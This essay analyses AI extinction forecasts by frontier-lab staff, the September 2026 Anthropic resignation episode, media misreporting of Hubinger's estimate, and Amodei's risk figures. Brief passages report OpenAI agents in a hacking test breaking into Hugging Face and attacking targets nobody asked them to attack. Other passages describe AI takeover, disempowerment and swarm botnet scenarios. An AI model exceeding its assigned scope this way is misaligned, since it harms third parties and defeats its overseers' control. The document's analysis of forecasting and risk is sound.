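# Extinction forecasts by senior AI lab staff: how far they differ, over what time horizons, and how to weigh them

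## What a forecast of extinction says

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence believe that it could kill everyone, and several of them have estimated the probability. They work, or recently worked, at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the industry calls frontier labs. Their estimates range from near zero to far above 50%. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because the estimates refer to different events, cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. A reader has to check these differences before comparing two estimates.

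Senior staff means executives, chief scientists and research leaders, including those who recently held such posts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, qualifies. So does Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Paul Christiano qualifies both as a former head of alignment at OpenAI and as a member of its board and safety committee, which he joined that same week. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known pessimist, does not qualify, because the research institute he founded is not a frontier lab.

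People in the field call such a figure a "p(doom)", where p stands for probability and doom for whatever disaster the speaker has in mind. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many of the early arguments about AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that frightening the public was good marketing. The term reached a wider audience in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn about where the technology was going.

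### A percentage with nothing to count

A forecast that gives human extinction a 10% chance expresses a degree of belief. The forecaster expects extinction about as much as she expects to draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. A weather forecaster can base a 10% chance of rain on thousands of earlier days with similar pressure and wind, about a tenth of which had rain. There is no such record for extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct. The extinction forecaster's belief is personal, but it must be consistent. Her probabilities that extinction will and will not happen must add up to 100%, and she cannot think extinction by 2036 more likely than extinction by 2046, since the longer period includes the shorter one.

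Critics consider p(doom) worthless. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it rests on the speaker's reputation rather than on data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) partly supports her, finding no standard method for calculating the figure. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, gives an estimate of 10–20% himself. Yet he told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

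An executive who gives a probability of extinction tells the public how likely they think it is, even though nobody has measured the risk. One who says 10% considers extinction far more likely than one who says 0.01%, and both are clearer than one who says he is "concerned". Whether an executive's belief is a good guide to the actual risk is a separate question.

### Event, horizon, condition, firmness

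To be understood, a forecaster has to state four things: the event, the time horizon within which it would happen, anything that would have to happen first, and how confident she is in the number. Speakers often leave out at least one. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed some of the meanings he had come across. Some people meant that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, others within 80 to 200 years. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently meant "ever". Others meant that everyone dies shortly after someone builds superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

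Extinction is the narrowest of the outcomes that such forecasts usually address. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it literally, as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. People live all over the planet, and some depend very little on power grids or trade, so a scenario that ends with the collapse of civilisation leaves out what kills the survivors.

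Disempowerment is the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's direction. People might remain numerous and even rich. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route to it, in which institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people keep the formal right to overrule the systems but can no longer do so in practice. Heavy reliance on machines does not meet the definition if people can still realistically reverse it.

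In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control although nobody meant to give it to them. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the case in which this permanently disempowers nearly all humans. He counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, though he concedes that someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future would consider the loss much smaller. A takeover need not kill anyone, and people could cause extinction without one by using an obedient AI to design a weapon that kills everybody.

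"X-risk", short for existential risk, normally covers disempowerment as well as extinction, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it only for extinction caused by AI, and says so before he discusses any probability in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Surveys can also combine the two outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who puts extinction at 1% and disempowerment that people survive at 14% would answer 15%, as would a respondent who puts extinction at 14% and disempowerment that people survive at 1%.

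A reader's comment on King's essay uses an invented conversation to show how two people can misunderstand each other's p(doom). Alice says 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humans will very probably stay in charge. In fact, Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and considers that acceptable. They almost entirely agree about what will happen and disagree about whether it is tolerable, but neither can tell this from the numbers they exchanged.

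A forecast's time horizon can easily change when others report it. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but, a few lines later, restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) has the same date in its headline. A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Keeping the same percentage but moving the deadline to 2030 makes the claim much stronger than Hubinger's, because it leaves less than half the time.

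**The condition.** Many estimates hold only if somebody builds superintelligence. Write E for extinction within some period and S for the arrival of superintelligence within it. Then

P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives, a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it does, and almost no chance that AI causes extinction otherwise. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10%. She could consistently tell one interviewer 20% and another 10% if the first asked about the risk given superintelligence and the second asked about the overall risk.

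Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records that he wants probabilities that depend on what people do. The post recommends that people at least separate the risk "if we build superintelligence soon", under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One reader objected that developers will no longer be using present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger, and others would then quote it as the overall risk. This is a fair warning about how people will use the number, but it is not a reason to leave the condition unstated.

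Two people can both put the chance of extinction at 10% but differ in how firmly they hold that estimate. One has worked through the arguments for years and would hardly move. The other chose 10% because zero seemed far too low and 50% far too high, and a good afternoon's conversation might take her to 2% or to 40%. A range conveys this difference better than a single figure. Outsiders tend to miss it. Axios observes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it as it would hear a one-in-ten chance of an aircraft crashing. The uncertainty is not reassuring, because further argument might raise the estimate as well as lower it.

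Take, then, the bare sentence "There is a 10% chance of doom from AI", and fill it in three ways:

- There is a 10% chance that AI kills every human being by the end of 2036.
- There is a 10% chance that by 2100 people have permanently lost control of their future to AI, whether or not anyone has died.
- If a company builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone.

Someone can accept the sentence about lost control and still consistently put the chance of extinction by 2036 at one in ten thousand. Someone who accepts the sentence about superintelligence, but thinks there is only an even chance that anyone ever builds it, must put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 5%, but need not accept any date. Only the sentence with the 2036 deadline gives a direct reason to fear extinction in the next ten years.

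### Sincere, calibrated, true

Once the claim is clear, three separate questions remain. Is the speaker sincere, meaning that she believes the number she gives? Is she calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the things she gives a 10% chance happen? And is the claim true, meaning that AI will kill everyone within the period?

Whether a forecaster believes a forecast is a separate question from whether it comes true. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI who had correctly forecast a lady's death. The king decided to execute him, but first asked the astrologer when he expected to die. He said he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live. The astrologer had a motive to say this whether or not he believed it, and it could still have come true. A preacher who sells his house because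 he expects the world to end on Tuesday is clearly sincere, even though his forecast turns out to be wrong.

The same confusion surrounded Hubinger's post. Many people took it for fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. If they were right, he was insincere, but that would not make superintelligence any safer. A sincere forecast can also be poorly calibrated, and Yudkowsky complains that most people who exchange these numbers have never had even elementary training in calibration.

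A single outcome can prove a forecaster wrong only if she was certain. If she gave a 10% chance of extinction before 2037 and humanity survives, she wasn't necessarily wrong, because she also gave survival a 90% chance. To judge her, an outsider needs a record of many forecasts and a way of scoring them.

### Keeping score when one outcome leaves no scorekeeper

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing experts' predictions, has a method that Harford sums up briefly: tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline, and wait. The usual score comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a long argument at the US Weather Bureau and elsewhere about how to tell a good weather forecast from a bad one. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared gap between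 forecast and outcome, averaged over all *n* forecasts:

B = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability as a fraction, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. If she believes the probability is q but announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when she announces q.

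One forecaster might put the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another at 1%. If extinction does not happen, the rule gives the 10% forecast a score of 0.01 and the 1% forecast a score of 0.0001. If it does happen, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, but nobody would be alive to calculate them. So whenever someone can calculate the scores, the lower forecast does better, and a forecast of 0% does best.

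Survival does little to show which forecaster was better, because both expected it, one at 90% and the other at 99%. Their scores differ a hundredfold, but both are close to perfect. Suppose an observer began by thinking the two equally likely to have the right probability. After ten years of survival, her confidence in the 1% forecaster should be 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, a rise of two percentage points. She can't repeat the test for extinction as she could for rain. Over a hundred days, a 10% forecast of rain implies about ten wet days and a 1% forecast about one, so counting them would soon show which forecaster was worse.

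Even the two points are open to doubt. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), a paper in *Nature* about physical disasters that would destroy the Earth, argues that we can't infer how rare such events are from the planet's long survival, because observers can exist only in places that escaped them. By the same reasoning, anyone alive to check the forecasts in 2037 would find that humanity had survived, whichever forecast was more accurate.

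Researchers have therefore looked for something else to score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest asking about early warning signs, because those questions can be resolved within a few years. They also propose Reciprocal Scoring, in which organisers randomly assign forecasters with strong records to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The results are available in days, but they measure how well good forecasters predict one another's answers, and the whole group could share the same error. Karger and colleagues themselves say that such scores are imperfect proxies and should be treated with caution.

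Tetlock is now also part of a project that asks AI forecasters about disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. By Harford's account, these forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Unlike most p(doom) estimates, these figures specify an event and a deadline. But some seven billion people would survive that event, and nobody has found a way to score the further judgement needed to estimate the probability of extinction.

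## The warnings by Anthropic staff in September 2026

Hubinger made his estimate of more than 10% public in response to a colleague's resignation. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his equity vested.

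Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". A few posts later, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", a claim that his colleagues took up. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him in private that they are afraid.

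Hubinger quoted that post and added, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He thought the company was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) embeds the original post.

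The two posts came 83 minutes apart. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gives their times as 12:04 and 1:27 a.m. on 9 September, but those are in universal time. In California it was still the late afternoon and early evening of the 8th. Some news reports got the dates wrong. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives the right day for Coxon's announcement, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) puts it on Monday. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* puts Hubinger's reply a day later.

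Reporters also disagreed about Hubinger's job. He was Anthropic's Alignment Science lead, the title that Maxwell, Nolan and Zeteo all give. The journalist Yashar Ali (2026) called him the company's "current Head of Alignment Stress-Testing", which seems to be an earlier post, since Hubinger used to run a team that looked for mistakes in Anthropic's own approach to safety. The Next Web called him "a serving executive", although he leads research and does not run the company. His title affects how people hear the number. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most non-technical people take "10%" from an alignment science lead to be an expert estimate.

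Samuel Marks posted the same evening, in a personal capacity. He led an oversight team at Anthropic, which Nolan calls Cognitive Oversight and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* calls scalable oversight. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen in the next few years. He added: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." His warning covers a wider range of outcomes than Hubinger's over a shorter period, and he gave no probability.

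Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton also backed Coxon, calling his account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote on 11 September that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thought that AI agents smarter than any living human might exist within a couple of years and that humanity might not survive the change, though he did not put a number on that risk either.

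Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied to Hubinger within hours. "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," he wrote, but he found the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

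Alex Turner, a research scientist who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### What Coxon could know

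Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, and the word "could" makes his claim weaker than it sounds. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.1% believes that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and so does one who puts it at 50%, but the second estimate should alarm the public far more.

Testing the claim properly would require an anonymous survey inside the labs that asked everyone the same question, with "extinction" and "by the end of 2030" spelled out. The organisers would publish all the answers and the number of people who declined. Coxon had no such survey, only three years of conversations with colleagues. He told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were already on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction".

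The replies partly support Coxon. Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Turner all wrote, under their own names, that the belief is common among people who do this work. Axios had also been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and found them increasingly frightened. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that the fear is real and shared by more than a few eccentric colleagues.

How common it is remains unknown, because the people who replied were not a random sample. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to join a thread about it, and Zeteo was deliberately collecting people who had given warnings. They also did not all write independently, since Wolfe was answering Hubinger, who was answering Coxon, in front of a very large audience. Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. By comparison, Jan Leike's post about resigning from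 OpenAI over safety in May 2024 drew 6.1 million.

Lichtenberg connects the episode to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time somebody repeats it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. It can also make agreement look wider than it is, so the view count doesn't measure how many lab staff share the fear.

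Another bias is that Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Turner all worked on safety, which people often choose because AI already worries them. Their fear is weaker evidence of what people learn inside a lab than the same fear would be in someone hired for another reason. Coxon's fear is stronger evidence because his job was to make models more capable, but he is only one person.

His claim also fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole. In his thread, as quoted by CTech, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic staff understand them well. If he is right about OpenAI, "the people building AI" cannot mean nearly all of them.

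Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly is a separate claim about conduct, and it would need evidence of what the companies did. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but he said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Outsiders can assess that prediction about incentives without inside information.

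### Hubinger's estimate, now and in 2022

Hubinger gave an unusually specific forecast, his own probability that all humans will be dead by September 2036. He did not say how confident he was in that number or whether it depended on anything else happening first.

Soon afterwards, he supplied part of the condition in a follow-up post. He wrote that "the risk from present models is low", and that he was worried about superintelligence arising as AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Gaydio quotes him as writing that this "is happening faster than we thought". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman report in the CNN story *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he also pointed to Anthropic's own risk report. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company directed the reporters to his follow-up post and did not retract the estimate.

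The August report he referred to gave a low rating to the risk that highly capable AI would carry out research on its own with catastrophic results. Maxwell notes that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration".

The follow-up therefore puts nearly all of the danger in systems that nobody has built yet. If AI can cause extinction only by way of superintelligence, his estimate requires

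P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given superintelligence) > 0.10.

People can give the same forecast of ">10%" and still disagree a great deal about how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive before the deadline only has to believe that, if it does, it has about an 11% chance of killing everyone by then. Someone who puts its arrival at 50% has to believe that chance is more than 20%, and someone who puts its arrival at 25% has to believe it is more than 40%. Hubinger gave neither probability, so we can't tell which of these views is closest to his.

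To support the estimate, he would have had to give both factors, with his reasons, and explain how a superintelligence that people had failed to align would kill everybody. He instead cited the speed of progress and the lack of a plan. He is a strong witness on the lack of a plan, since his own team would be expected to produce one, and anyone who disagrees could refute him by naming a plan.

Marks wrote that, insofar as there is a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He added that present methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Wang likewise saw no viable scientific plan yet.

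The agreement of three people from one company is good evidence that the plan does not exist, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is. A reader who accepts that there is no plan could still put extinction by 2036 at 1%, because she expects superintelligence to take thirty years or researchers to solve the problem in time, while another could put it at 60%. The Next Web rightly described the reported figure as a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast.

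Hubinger seems to have been much more pessimistic in the past. A participant in an online discussion about AI doom, apparently in 2023, wrote that Hubinger had been "at 80%" about a year earlier. If both figures describe the same thing, he has become far more optimistic, and critics could fairly ask why he is alarming the public now.

The 80% figure, however, is another person's summary, with no event or deadline specified. In such discussions "doom" usually covers disempowerment as well as extinction, over an unlimited period. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom of any kind, at any time, at 80%, and thinks that half of those outcomes would kill everyone and that a third of the extinctions would happen within ten years. Her probability of extinction within the decade is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 13%. She could have written 80% in 2022 and ">10%" in 2026 without changing her mind.

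Hubinger's figure for the decade is probably not far above 10%. He stated only a minimum, "more than 10%", which strictly allows even 80%, but someone who thought extinction within ten years was 80% likely would hardly put it that way. We cannot tell from the second-hand 80% whether his figure for doom at any time has fallen since 2022. The one change he described in September suggests more worry, because he had come to think that AI was improving itself faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

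### Does concern rise with seniority?

If Marks is right that more senior people are more concerned, the natural inference is that learning more makes people more frightened. Senior staff see unreleased models and confidential results. If that knowledge raises their estimates of extinction risk, outsiders should raise theirs too.

He offered no evidence for it. Testing it would take a survey at several companies that recorded each person's rank and the probability they gave for the same event by the same date. We also can't infer a probability from the word "concerned". A director may worry more than a new graduate about the same 5% risk because she feels responsible for it.

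The closest things to corroboration are Coxon's remark about executives who express their fear privately and the open letter of July 2026, in which more than a thousand staff of frontier labs asked the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter. Both sources show that some senior people are worried, but neither compares them with junior people. Signing the letter also didn't require endorsing a probability of extinction.

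If a survey did find that concern rises with seniority, the mix of jobs at each level might explain it. Imagine a lab where safety researchers put the risk at 20% and everybody else puts it at 5%, whatever their rank. If safety researchers make up half of the senior staff but only a fifth of the junior staff, the senior average is 12.5% and the junior average is 8%, even though nobody changed their mind when they were promoted.

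Anthropic's history gives this worry some basis. Gold and colleagues recall that its founders left OpenAI over safety concerns. The company's most senior people were therefore worried before it existed, so one would expect the pattern there even if years of work on AI taught people nothing about the risk. A better test would follow the same people over time, or compare senior and junior staff within one team. Until somebody does that, his remark is an insider's impression, which may well be accurate but gives outsiders little evidence about how large the risk is.

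### How the number changed in the retelling

Hubinger's estimate had three parts that a careless writer could omit: "more than", "all humans" and "within the next decade". CNN made the worst error when Gold and colleagues reported that he believed the chance was "under 10% over the next decade". Perhaps someone misread the ">" sign, which he had used in place of words. The error turned a minimum into a maximum, so CNN's version would be consistent even with a belief that the risk was one in a million.

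More often, writers changed the deadline. Axios opened its report by saying the researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although it quoted Hubinger correctly a few lines later. paddo gave his estimate as "over 10% this decade". The Irish Times and Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030.

The mistake has an obvious origin. Hubinger's post embedded Coxon's, which included the words "by the end of the decade", and began by calling Coxon correct. A hurried reader would naturally attach the 10% to Coxon's date. But Hubinger endorsed only the statement that people believe AI *could* kill everyone by then, and he gave his own period for the probability.

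In *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, Leong (2026) mixed up the two posts the other way round, attributing Hubinger's date to Coxon. He also misidentified Coxon as a safety researcher, which might lead readers to think that an AI safety specialist had made the forecast.

Much of Hubinger's 10% may well fall in the 2030s, because he thinks present models pose little risk and superintelligence would have to come first. He might give extinction by 2030 only a 2% or 3% chance, but he has not said, and nobody can work it out from the 10%.

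Maxwell made two smaller changes. Her headline drops "more than" before "10%", and her summary says that AI could kill everyone "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not set. Read literally, his estimate already allows for the possibility that companies or governments develop good safeguards before 2036. If it applied only to a future without them, the overall risk would be lower than 10%, so her wording could make his forecast seem more reassuring than it was.

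Some writers made the group sound more uniform than it was. Zeteo counted Wolfe among nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", though he had said he did not know his probability of extinction. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 10% estimate from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers and called the two close. The survey estimate also covered equally severe outcomes that people might survive, so the similar figures are weak evidence of agreement.

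These details mattered because politicians reacted at once. Gaydio reported that on 9 September Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an international treaty. A minister deciding how quickly to negotiate a treaty would want to know whether the estimate ran to 2030 or 2036.

### Who disagreed

The objections that The Next Web gathered that week came from outside the labs. Of the lab staff who replied, Wolfe came closest to expressing a reservation. He declined to put a number on extinction but shared the alarm about the pace. In a statement to CNBC, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, but neither endorsed nor disputed the estimate. The lack of open disagreement is only weak evidence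 that everyone at Anthropic agreed, because an employee who thought Hubinger was badly wrong would have had to contradict a senior colleague in public, weeks before the company hoped to sell its shares.

Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harms, but he did not explain how they would deal with a superintelligence that nobody could align. He was also not neutral, since the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over military use of its models.

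Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a persistent critic of the industry, had a better objection. He told Business Insider that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. A forecast of literal extinction depends on how a superintelligence would reach every last person, and neither of Hubinger's posts explained this. Someone persuaded by Marcus could still fear an enormous disaster. To defend his figure against this objection, Hubinger would need either a specific route to extinction or a reason to think that something far more intelligent than people would find one they cannot foresee.

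In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the warnings were really about one narrow kind of system, in which a conventional program prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and repeats. He wrote that the danger comes when companies give such an agent hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards and leave it to run unsupervised for days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Newport wants companies to stop building these agents, and thinks that doing so would cost them almost nothing in projected revenue.

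Newport misread Hubinger, whose follow-up had said that the risk from present models was low and that the danger lay in their successors. He was also unfair in writing that the researchers had declared no interest in stopping, since Marks had written that many AI developer staff desperately want to slow down. But Newport's doubt that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own does bear on the estimate. He thinks the models' abilities are patchier and more limited than the companies' announcements suggest. If he is right, the first of the factors Hubinger multiplied is close to zero for this kind of system, and the 10% would have to come from some other technology that arrives before 2036.

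## Figures given by chief executives

Dario Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, had been giving a figure in public for three years when Hubinger posted his estimate. In October 2023, on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast, Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That figure combined the risks of a model going wrong by itself, people or governments misusing one, AI provoking conflict between states, and society being unable to cope with the change.

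That event is much broader than extinction. A nuclear war would count even if most people survived it, and a dictatorship that AI made permanent might count too. Amodei set no deadline, and he did not say whether the range depended on somebody building superintelligence.

### Amodei's later figures

Amodei gave his best-known number on 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%.

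Amodei's figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes between very good and very bad. He is unlikely to have meant that literally. He may have been dividing the future loosely into good and bad, or he may count anything far short of his hopes as very bad. Either way, a good part of the 25% probably consists of outcomes that people survive. Axios nevertheless explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster", though Amodei had used neither description.

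Axios also noted that he had given 25% before, but left out the lower end of his 2023 range. The new figure looks unchanged when compared with the top of that range, but much higher when compared with its midpoint, 17.5%. He may have been quoting the top of the same range.

In June 2026 Amodei returned to the full range of 10–25%, shortly after Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript with a written summary, describes the event as "civilizational collapse". That could be narrower than the event he described in 2023, since a stable dictatorship is not a collapse, but the phrase may come from the summary rather than from Amodei. He again gave no deadline.

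Amodei and Hubinger might agree, but their figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger was talking about everyone being dead by 2036 and Amodei's estimates cover bad outcomes more broadly. For Amodei to share Hubinger's view, at least 40% of the bad outcomes in his 25% estimate would have to be extinction within the decade (0.10 / 0.25), and at the bottom of his range all of them would. The long-term danger Amodei tends to describe is disempowerment, which Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports as AI that takes away human agency.

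### Why the range stayed where it was

Amodei's range stayed the same, although AI changed greatly between the first of these interviews and the last. He has written that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents. By June 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model called Mythos, which had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

Leaving the estimate unchanged can be reasonable. A forecaster who expected rapid progress has no reason to raise her estimate when it arrives, and Amodei told Chang that he had been watching a smooth exponential for his whole career and was in one sense not surprised. Bad news may also have cancelled out good news. In the same interview he called AI "a bigger and bigger risk" and said he was "increasingly optimistic" that people would get through it. He may also be repeating 10–25% as a stock answer because journalists keep asking, without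 working it out afresh each time.

The unchanged range became harder to defend after the summer. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers spent it on alignment. PBS News highlighted the same sentence in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

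If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, progress that arrives a year or two earlier than expected should raise it. By his own reasoning, Amodei's estimate should have been higher in September than in June, unless he had become more hopeful about alignment research or expected the industry to take his advice and slow down. He has not drawn attention to any change in the range since June.

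### The essays of 2026

Amodei's long essays are more informative than the percentages. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he asked readers to picture as 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him as saying that AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years. He wrote that if progress continued at the same exponential rate, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years at most.

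This partly supplies the condition missing from his estimate, because it shows that he expects something close to superintelligence soon. If he puts the chance of its arrival at 90%, and nearly all the danger comes from it, his overall estimate of 25% implies a risk of about 28% once it exists, so his overall and conditional risks are almost the same.

Of the harms the essay describes, biological attacks worried him most, because AI could give a disturbed individual the skills of a trained virologist. He did not expect an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he thought someone might well carry out one with millions of casualties within a few years. An attack that killed eight million people would be by far the worst act of terrorism in history, but 99.9% of humanity would survive it. Even his most frightening concrete example would therefore not cause extinction unless something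 else followed.

Amodei was scornful of the idea that powerful AI must inevitably turn on people, and thought the argument for it relied on hidden assumptions. One response, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, objected that what he called an assumption was "a carefully argued conclusion". The dispute matters for his number because anyone who accepts the pessimists' argument will put the risk given superintelligence far above 28%, so Amodei needs to show where that argument fails.

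In January he also thought that slowing down was close to hopeless, because if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the legal power to stop dangerous deployments. In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His position had changed a great deal in eight months, though he still opposed a complete stop.

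He attributed the change to the acceleration over the summer and to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of" taking over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is the closest his warnings come to a dated forecast, and people will be able to compare it with what AI can do when the period ends in September 2027. But it concerns only what a swarm could do, and the damage is to property.

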